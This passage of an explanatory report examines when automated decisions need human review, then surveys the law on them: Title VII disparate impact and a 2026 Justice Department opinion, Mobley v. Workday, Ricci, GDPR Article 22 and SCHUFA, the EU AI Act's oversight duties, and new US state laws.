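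The organization can reduce this gap by using each successful appeal to find similar cases. If staff learn from an appeal that the program misread seasonal earnings, they can look for everyone with the same income pattern and correct the decisions about them too, whether or not they complained. EDPS also recommends collecting feedback from the people affected, including anonymous reports of errors, and telling them what changed because of it.

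### Matching review to the decision

Having a person review decisions before they take effect suits those that do serious harm and are hard to reverse, such as jailing a defendant, stopping a benefit or accusing someone of fraud. The review is worth the delay only if the reviewer has information or expertise that the machine lacks. An agency can also limit review to unfavorable decisions. For example, a program might approve straightforward benefit claims at once and send every proposed refusal to a caseworker. This protects people from wrongful refusals and gives staff more time to review each proposed refusal, but it doesn't catch claims the program wrongly approves.

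Monitoring totals is better when the harm lies in a pattern across many cases, as it can when software ranks job candidates or selects patients for extra care. Someone needs the authority to order changes when the totals show a problem.

An appeal can be enough when a mistake is quick and easy to reverse, and the person affected will notice it and can prove it. This is true, for example, when a parking permit is automatically refused because of an outdated address. Rejected job applicants are in a much weaker position because they rarely know why they were rejected or who got the job. A jailed defendant who wins an appeal cannot get back the days already spent in jail.

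Some decisions should not involve a machine at all. The EDPS argues that organizations should reject systems that are scientifically unreliable or violate fundamental rights, such as emotion recognition in recruitment. A reviewer cannot correct a reading of a candidate's face that had no valid basis. Huq adds that machine learning is poorly suited to questions of cause or moral judgment, and that it requires large numbers of similar past cases. These limits exclude many of the questions that courts decide at trial.

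Refusing to automate can also lead to worse results. In 2018, Flint, Michigan, stopped using a highly effective machine learning tool for locating defective water pipes. Under pressure from the community, the city went back to having people choose where to look, and they found defective pipes far less often.

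## What the law requires of automated decisions and their reviewers

The law limits an organization's choice of whether people or machines make its decisions. For the most part, American law forbids discrimination and lets the organization choose how to decide. European law also regulates the method and gives people some rights to have a human involved.

### How a disparate-impact claim works

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers to discriminate by race, color, religion, sex or national origin. Its original text covered only decisions made "because of" such a characteristic, which is disparate treatment. The Supreme Court extended it to disparate impact in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971). Duke Power had required a high school diploma or a passing score on an intelligence test. Both requirements excluded Black applicants at a higher rate than white applicants, and neither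 had much to do with how well people did the job. The Court held that the requirements were unlawful even without a discriminatory motive, and Congress added disparate impact to the statute in 1991.

Once a claim gets as far as a trial, it has three steps:

1. The applicant identifies a particular employment practice and shows that it causes a disparate impact.
2. The employer shows that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity.
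3. If the employer succeeds, the applicant can still win by showing that it refuses to adopt an equally effective alternative with less impact.

Suppose screening software advances 60 percent of men and 40 percent of women, an impact ratio of 0.67. The employer might show that people with higher scores later did better at the job. The applicant might then offer a second model that predicts performance just as well and has a ratio of 0.85, and the employer loses if it refuses to switch.

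The requirement to name a particular practice is hard to apply to machine learning, where hundreds of inputs can combine into one score. The statute lets an applicant treat the whole process as one practice if its elements cannot be separated for analysis, and this may be true of many models.

The four-fifths rule comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, not from Title VII itself. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces the statute, adopted the guidelines with three other federal bodies in 1978. The guidelines treat a selection procedure with an adverse impact as discriminatory unless the employer has validated it, usually with a study showing that it predicts or reflects job performance.

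### The Justice Department's opinion of June 2026

On June 9, 2026, the Justice Department declared those guidelines unconstitutional. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), written at the request of the EEOC's chair, argues that nearly every hiring method has a disparate impact on some group, so employers who fear lawsuits will make decisions based on race to keep results even across groups. The Constitution forbids the government to discriminate by race, and in the Office's view it also forbids the government to pressure employers into doing so.

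The Office read the statute narrowly to avoid finding it invalid, treating disparate impact as a way to "smoke out" probable intentional discrimination. It relied on *Louisiana v. Callais*, a 2026 voting rights case in which the Supreme Court limited liability to circumstances that strongly suggest intent.

This reading makes each step harder for the applicant. She must prove that the practice itself caused the gap and allege facts showing this from the start. The employer needs only a rational business purpose, and the Office presumes that aptitude tests, background checks and SAT scores are related to the job. Any alternative she proposes must serve the employer equally well, including on cost, and she loses if its cost or effectiveness is "reasonably debatable".

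That last condition would defeat many challenges to software. Measured accuracy always has a margin of error, so an employer could often argue that it was debatable whether two models were equally accurate, even if one had a much smaller gap.

The Office also objects to the cost of validation. It counts 34 "essential" documentation requirements for a study showing that a test's scores correlate with job performance, and 19 for a study showing that the test's content represents the job. The complaint is fair, but a lighter form of validation would address it without presuming that tests are valid.

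*Griggs* is the main obstacle to the Office's reading, because the Supreme Court found Duke Power liable even though the lower courts had found no intent to discriminate. The Office replies that there was at least a serious risk of intent, since the company had segregated its jobs by race and introduced a new written test on the day Title VII took effect. But the Court said that Congress had aimed the law at the consequences of employment practices, not only at the motives behind them.

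The 1991 amendment is another obstacle. In 1989 the Supreme Court gave applicants the burden of proving that a selection method lacked a business justification, and Congress reversed that rule in the amendment. Presuming that most selection methods are job-related gives much of the burden back to applicants. The constitutional question also remains open, because the Court expressly declined to decide it in 2009.

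A test of probable intent works poorly for automated systems. The health-care program that predicted costs underrated sick Black patients, but nobody intended this, and predicting costs was reasonable for an insurer. An employer that made a similar mistake in hiring would probably satisfy the Office's standard.

Such opinions guide federal agencies but do not bind courts. DirectEmployers (2026), an employers' association, noted that the law had not immediately changed. Job applicants can still sue under the statute, and judges will decide whether to accept the Office's reasoning. Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026) warned that the opinion did not permit employers to stop monitoring their selection tools. By then the Justice Department and the EEOC had already dropped disparate impact from their own enforcement, following a 2025 executive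 order.

The agencies have since acted on the opinion. OPM, the federal government's personnel office, removed the Uniform Guidelines from its hiring rules. According to Venable's *EEOC Rescinds Affirmative Action Guidelines* (2026), the EEOC withdrew its 1979 guidelines on affirmative action, effective July 6, so employers can no longer defend a preference by saying they relied on the guidelines in good faith. J. J. Keller's *EEOC rescinds guidance on voluntary affirmative action plans* (2026) notes that the withdrawal does not reverse the two Supreme Court decisions that allowed some voluntary plans.

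The EEOC announced in its regulatory agenda that it intended to rescind the Uniform Guidelines, as National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026) reported in July. By October it had sent a proposed rescission to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. On October 28 the EEOC also voted to rescind its 2012 guidance on arrest and conviction records, effective immediately. It added that employers did not have to abandon lawful practices they had adopted because of that guidance.

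If federal agencies rescind the Uniform Guidelines, the four-fifths rule will lose its main federal source. Courts could still hear statistical evidence of disparate impact, and New York City's hiring law would still require impact ratios.

### Lending

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids lenders to discriminate on the basis of race, sex, age and several other characteristics, but its text does not mention disparate impact. Lenders long faced disparate-impact claims because Regulation B, which implements the Act, recognized an "effects test". In April 2026 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau removed that test, effective in July. The Supreme Court has never decided whether the Act itself allows disparate-impact claims, so a plaintiff could still try to bring one. Mortgages are also covered by the Fair Housing Act, under which the Court accepted disparate-impact claims in 2015.

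A lender that refuses credit must give the applicant the specific main reasons or say how to get them. Title VII gives job applicants no such right. Someone refused credit for "too many recent credit inquiries" can check that claim, but does not learn whether the lender refuses more women than men for the same reason.

### Suing the vendor: *Mobley v. Workday*

The most closely watched American case on hiring software is against Workday, which supplied the software to the employers doing the hiring. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform and says he got none of them. He alleges that Workday's screening tools discriminated by race, age and disability. He applied for one job at 12:55 a.m. and was rejected less than an hour later, which suggests that no person read the application.

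Workday argued that discrimination law covers employers and employment agencies, not software vendors. The US District Court for the Northern District of California dismissed Mobley's first complaint, and according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse he filed a more detailed one in February 2024. The court's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024) let the case proceed on the theory that Workday acted as the employers' agent.

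The three federal laws against employment discrimination, one covering race and sex, one age, and one disability, each define "employer" to include "any agent" of an employer. In Mobley v. Workday, Judge Rita Lin held that a vendor can be liable as an agent when employers delegate to it a function they traditionally perform, such as rejecting applicants. She rejected the claim that Workday was an employment agency because Mobley had not adequately alleged that the company finds workers for employers.

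At the hearing she had put a hypothetical case to Workday, in which a vendor knowingly sells a tool that screens out everyone who attended a historically Black college, to employers who don't know it does this. The employers' ignorance would protect them from liability for intentional discrimination, so it seemed that nobody would be liable unless the vendor was liable as an agent.

Judge Lin limited the agent theory by distinguishing software that takes part in the decision from software that applies an employer's criteria "in a rote way". A vendor whose software only applies an employer's filter for nursing licenses has probably not taken over the hiring function. Ranking applicants with a trained model is much closer to what Mobley alleged, though at this stage the court had to assume that his factual claims were true.

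In May 2025 the same court's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* allowed applicants aged 40 and over to join the age claim. People must opt in to a collective action, and preliminary certification mainly allows the court to notify them. Judge Lin reasoned that everyone in the group shared the central question of whether Workday's recommendations had a disparate impact on people over 40. Workday had said that the group might number hundreds of millions, but she answered that allegedly widespread discrimination was no reason to withhold notice.

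The Justice Department's opinion does not cover this age claim. The Office of Legal Counsel said that age does not raise the same constitutional problem as race and that its opinion did not address the age discrimination statute. Mobley's race claim, however, does fall under Title VII.

Three rulings in 2026 shaped the evidence and the claims. In May a magistrate judge refused to make Workday hand over its bias-testing data (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*). Attorney-client privilege protected the data because Workday's lawyers had curated it. A vendor that tests its software through its lawyers may therefore be able to keep the results from the people the software rejects. The privilege could also encourage vendors to test, since they need not fear that a bad result will be used against them.

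On June 22 Judge Lin allowed claims against Workday under California's Fair Employment and Housing Act to proceed. The plaintiffs had alleged that Workday designed and ran its tools from its California headquarters. According to *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* (Maatman, Brown and Underwood), she held that Workday could be directly liable for what it did there, whether or not its customers are liable. MLex's *US judge finds Workday must face Calif. discrimination claims* (2026) reported that the ruling extends to applicants outside California. State law could therefore protect people across the country who apply to a vendor's customers, even if federal agencies stop pursuing disparate impact.

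The June ruling also let one plaintiff proceed with a claim about proxies. According to HR Dive, she had survived cancer and has asthma, and she alleged that the tools screened her out using signs such as medical leave and patterns of treatment and recovery. Judge Lin dismissed another plaintiff's claim of discrimination against Asian Americans because the plaintiffs had added it without permission.

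In July the judge refused to let Workday appeal immediately on whether job applicants can bring disparate-impact claims under age discrimination law, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. A higher court could still rule later that they can't, which would end the age claim for every applicant.

Workday asked the court on November 10, 2026, to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people had joined, and to reject proposed classes for race, sex, age and disability (Bot Mutiny, *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action*, 2026). Workday says there is no evidence that its AI scored the great majority of those who joined. It also says that two companies built the three features at issue, that each customer decides whether to switch them on, and that each employer's recruiters decide whom to reject.

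These differences affect the final selections more than the scores. If the model itself gives older applicants lower scores, they all start at a disadvantage, which is the common harm Judge Lin identified in 2025. But if each employer's settings change the scores, Workday's argument is much stronger.

Workday also points out that the plaintiffs report the same results, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had enabled a challenged feature and from nearly 500 that had not. This is weak evidence that the software made no difference. People joined the case because employers had turned them down, so their accounts would look alike whether or not the software affected the decisions. A useful comparison would need the records of all applicants, older and younger, at both sets of employers.

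Workday says that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyze age, because the data obtained for the case did not include it. Graduation dates might substitute for age, as they have in another age discrimination case.

The court will hear both motions on March 9, 2027. Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*, explains that decertification would turn the collective into individual suits. Decertification would not decide whether the software discriminates, and few people could afford the experts needed to test a commercial model over one lost job.

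### How far the law lets an organization correct a gap

The law limits how an employer may close a gap it finds between groups. The Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids employers to adjust scores on employment-related tests, or to use different cutoffs, on the basis of race, color, religion, sex or national origin. Congress was reacting to a practice called race-norming, in which public employment offices reported an applicant's rank within their own racial group instead of among everyone who took the test.

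The ban rules out the separate thresholds that Hardt and colleagues proposed, at least when the score counts as a test. A model that ranks résumés might not be a "test" in the ordinary sense, but that argument would help an employer little, because giving men and women different cutoffs would still be disparate treatment.

*Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009) limits what an employer can do after seeing the results of a test. New Haven, Connecticut, gave its firefighters written and oral exams for promotion. On the lieutenant exam, 58 percent of White candidates, 32 percent of Black candidates and 20 percent of Hispanic candidates passed, so the impact ratios were 0.54 for Black candidates and 0.34 for Hispanic candidates. The city feared a lawsuit and threw out the results. The firefighters who would probably have been promoted, most of them White, sued.

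The Supreme Court ruled for the firefighters. A ratio below 0.8 was enough to start a disparate-impact claim, but to discard the results the city needed a "strong basis in evidence" that it would lose such a claim, either because the exams were unrelated to the job or because it had refused an equally valid alternative with less impact. The Court found no such evidence, so discarding the results because of race was disparate treatment.

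The Court also said that, before giving a test, an employer may consider how to design it so that everyone has a fair opportunity. Developers therefore have more freedom to change a system before it scores anyone. If they choose a better label, collect better data or remove an input that does not predict performance, every applicant still faces the same rule.

Constrained training is harder to classify. The finished model may apply one formula to everybody, but the developer used people's race or sex to shape it, sometimes with much the same effect as separate thresholds. A court could focus on the single formula or on the purpose behind it. The Office of Legal Counsel focuses on purpose and treats even a neutral change as intentional discrimination if an employer makes it to alter the racial balance.

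This creates a difficulty for the Office's own test, under which an applicant can win by showing that the employer refused an equally effective alternative with less disparate impact. To avoid losing such a claim, the employer has to look for these alternatives and compare their effects on each group. But if it adopts one because it has less disparate impact, it risks a claim from applicants disadvantaged by the change. Black and colleagues argue that companies have a duty to make this search, and would see choosing the less discriminatory model as complying with the law.

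Karvonen and Marks's edit to language models seems easier to defend because its purpose is equal treatment. It stops the model from using race or gender and adds no preference for any group. An employer would still need to check that it works equally well for everyone.

The 1991 ban does not mention age or disability. The Supreme Court has held that federal age law does not stop employers from favoring older workers over younger ones. The Americans with Disabilities Act does not let people without disabilities sue because an employer preferred someone with a disability. An employer could therefore lower a cutoff for applicants over 60 without breaking federal age law, but the 1991 ban prevents it from doing the same for women. Banks may not set separate lending thresholds for men and women either.

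European law also restricts automatic preferences. In *Kalanke* (1995), the EU's Court of Justice rejected a rule that gave equally qualified women priority wherever women were underrepresented. Two years later, in *Marschall*, it accepted a similar preference because the employer had to consider each candidate's circumstances and could still choose a man. A fixed bonus for women in a scoring program would be closer to the rule the Court rejected.

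### The right to a human decision in Europe

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to certain decisions based "solely" on automated processing. It covers decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, such as an automatic refusal of credit. Organizations may still automate such a decision if a contract requires it, a law authorizes it or the person has explicitly agreed. When they rely on a contract or consent, they must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the result. A law that authorizes automation must include its own suitable safeguards.

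Under the European data protection authorities' guidelines, a company cannot avoid the rules on "solely" automated decisions by having an employee approve every output. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data.

The Court of Justice's SCHUFA judgment of December 2023 closed another gap in the law. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gives lenders scores that estimate how likely people are to repay. A woman who had been refused a loan asked for details of her score. SCHUFA told her how scoring worked in general but would not reveal how it weighted different factors, and said the lender made the decision.

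The EU Court of Justice held that producing the credit score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The referring German court had found that banks refused consumer loans in almost all cases when the score was poor. On SCHUFA's view, the agency would have made no decision, and the bank would have had no details of the score to give the applicant. Judge Lin worried about a similar problem in *Mobley*, where the vendor could blame the employers, who might not know what the tool was doing.

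It is hard to prove how strongly a lender draws on a score just from how often its decisions agree with the score, so a lender that wants to show its independence would need the judgments its officers made before they saw the score.

In February 2025 the Court added that people are entitled to an intelligible explanation of how an automated decision used their data. Providing a complex formula does not meet this requirement. A company that claims a trade secret must give the information to a regulator or court, which then weighs the company's interest against the person's.

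All these rights belong to individuals. A woman who contests a loan refusal can correct her income record, but she has no right under Article 22 to learn how the lender treats women as a group. The GDPR also places special restrictions on the use of data on ethnicity, religion and health, which makes some gaps between groups harder to measure. These special restrictions do not cover sex or age.

### The EU AI Act

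The EU's AI Act of 2024 regulates AI systems according to how they are used. Its "high-risk" list includes software that screens job applicants, assesses people's creditworthiness or decides on public benefits. Three of the Act's articles matter most for fairness and human review.

Article 10 of the EU AI Act requires providers, the companies that develop high-risk AI systems, to use data that is relevant and sufficiently representative. They must examine the data for biases that could lead to discrimination and take steps to reduce them. The Act also partly lifts the GDPR's restrictions on processing sensitive data, such as ethnicity. Providers may process this data if doing so is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias and if they follow certain safeguards.

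Article 14 requires providers to design systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Reviewers must be able to understand a system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret and override the system's output, and stop the system. For some uses of face recognition, at least two qualified people must confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

Article 26 requires deployers, the organizations that use the systems, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Deployers must also monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months and tell people when it makes or helps make decisions about them. A separate article entitles someone harmed by such a decision to a clear explanation of the system's role in it.

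None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to start on August 2, 2026, but amendments adopted that year moved the date to December 2, 2027, for uses such as hiring, credit and benefits, and to August 2, 2028, for systems built into regulated products such as medical devices. Some bans already apply, including one on most uses of emotion recognition at work.

Scholars doubt that Article 14 will secure fairness. Ben Green examined 41 policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) and concluded that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight these policies expect. He warned that the policies can make a faulty system look legitimate. He proposed that agencies justify using an algorithm at all, and show that their form of oversight works, before adopting the algorithm.

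Johann Laux and Hannah Ruschemeier point out in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) that, under the Act, providers should enable awareness of automation bias, but the bias also depends on the reviewer's workload and surroundings, which the deployer controls. Awareness may also have little effect, since a warning did not make the professionals in Gaudeul's experiment more cautious.

Article 14 also does not require a check on whether the reviewer is biased. Even if the provider designs a perfectly clear interface, a loan officer could still favour men by approving those the system would refuse. Gillis's objection to testing the algorithm alone applies here, because the law's bias checks mainly cover the provider's data, before any reviewer has seen a case. Deployers' duty to monitor the system could fill this gap if regulators interpret it to include the final decisions. European equality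 law already applies to those decisions. It forbids neutral rules that put a protected group at a particular disadvantage, unless they are an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim.

### State laws in America

Colorado passed the first broad state law on algorithmic discrimination in 2024. It would have required developers and deployers to take reasonable care to protect people from discrimination, and deployers to carry out regular impact assessments. Legislators postponed its start to June 2026, then replaced it in May 2026. The new law, which applies from January 1, 2027, drops the duty of care and the assessments. It mainly requires that people be told about automated decisions, be able to correct their data, and have access to human review of an unfavorable result.

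One of California's two sets of rules, its employment regulations, has stated since October 2025 that the state's discrimination law covers automated systems. Employers must keep the related records for four years. A court judging a discrimination claim can consider whether the employer tested for bias, which gives employers a reason to test that federal law does not.

From January 2027, the state's privacy regulations add duties for businesses that use automated technology to make significant decisions. These businesses must notify people beforehand and explain on request how the system reached its result. They must also let people opt out, with some exceptions. For example, a business doesn't have to offer an opt-out if it lets people appeal to a human who can overturn the decision.

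These privacy rules cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. To fall outside them, a business needs a reviewer who knows how to interpret the output, considers it along with other relevant information and has the authority to change the decision. This definition is more useful than "a human in the loop", but a business could meet it and still give the reviewer too little time.

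Connecticut's SB 5, in force since October 1, 2026, bars employers from citing their use of AI as a defense against discrimination claims. Mills calls this the strictest provision on employers' liability in any state. The applicant still has to show that discrimination occurred. Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI that has the effect of discriminating, and from using zip codes as a proxy for protected groups.

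### What organizations must measure, disclose and let people contest

The table compares the main duties of the organization that uses a system, including those that have not yet taken effect.

| Law | Measure | Disclose | Contest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Title VII | No general duty to test for gaps | No notice that software was used | Complaint to the EEOC, then a lawsuit |
| Equal Credit Opportunity Act | No general duty to test for gaps | Specific reasons for refusing credit | Lawsuit |
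| New York City's Local Law 144 | Yearly impact ratios by race and sex | Summary of the audit and notice to candidates | No right to appeal the decision |
| GDPR | Assessment of risks to people's rights | Use of automation and the logic involved | Human intervention after a solely automated decision |
| EU AI Act, from December 2027 | Monitoring of the system in use | Notice, and an explanation on request | Complaint to a regulator |
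| California privacy rules, from January 2027 | Assessment of risks to privacy | Notice, and an explanation on request | Opt-out or human appeal, with exceptions |
| Colorado's new law, from January 2027 | No impact assessment | Notice and information after an unfavorable result | Correction of data and human review |

No law in the table sets a maximum gap between groups. The laws that give people the strongest rights to a human reviewer do not require organizations to publish selection rates. New York City does require this, but it gives rejected candidates no right to a review. An applicant elsewhere in the United States usually has to sue before she can demand figures on how a system treats her group. In *Mobley*, more than three years of litigation had produced neither the applicants' ages nor Workday's own bias tests.
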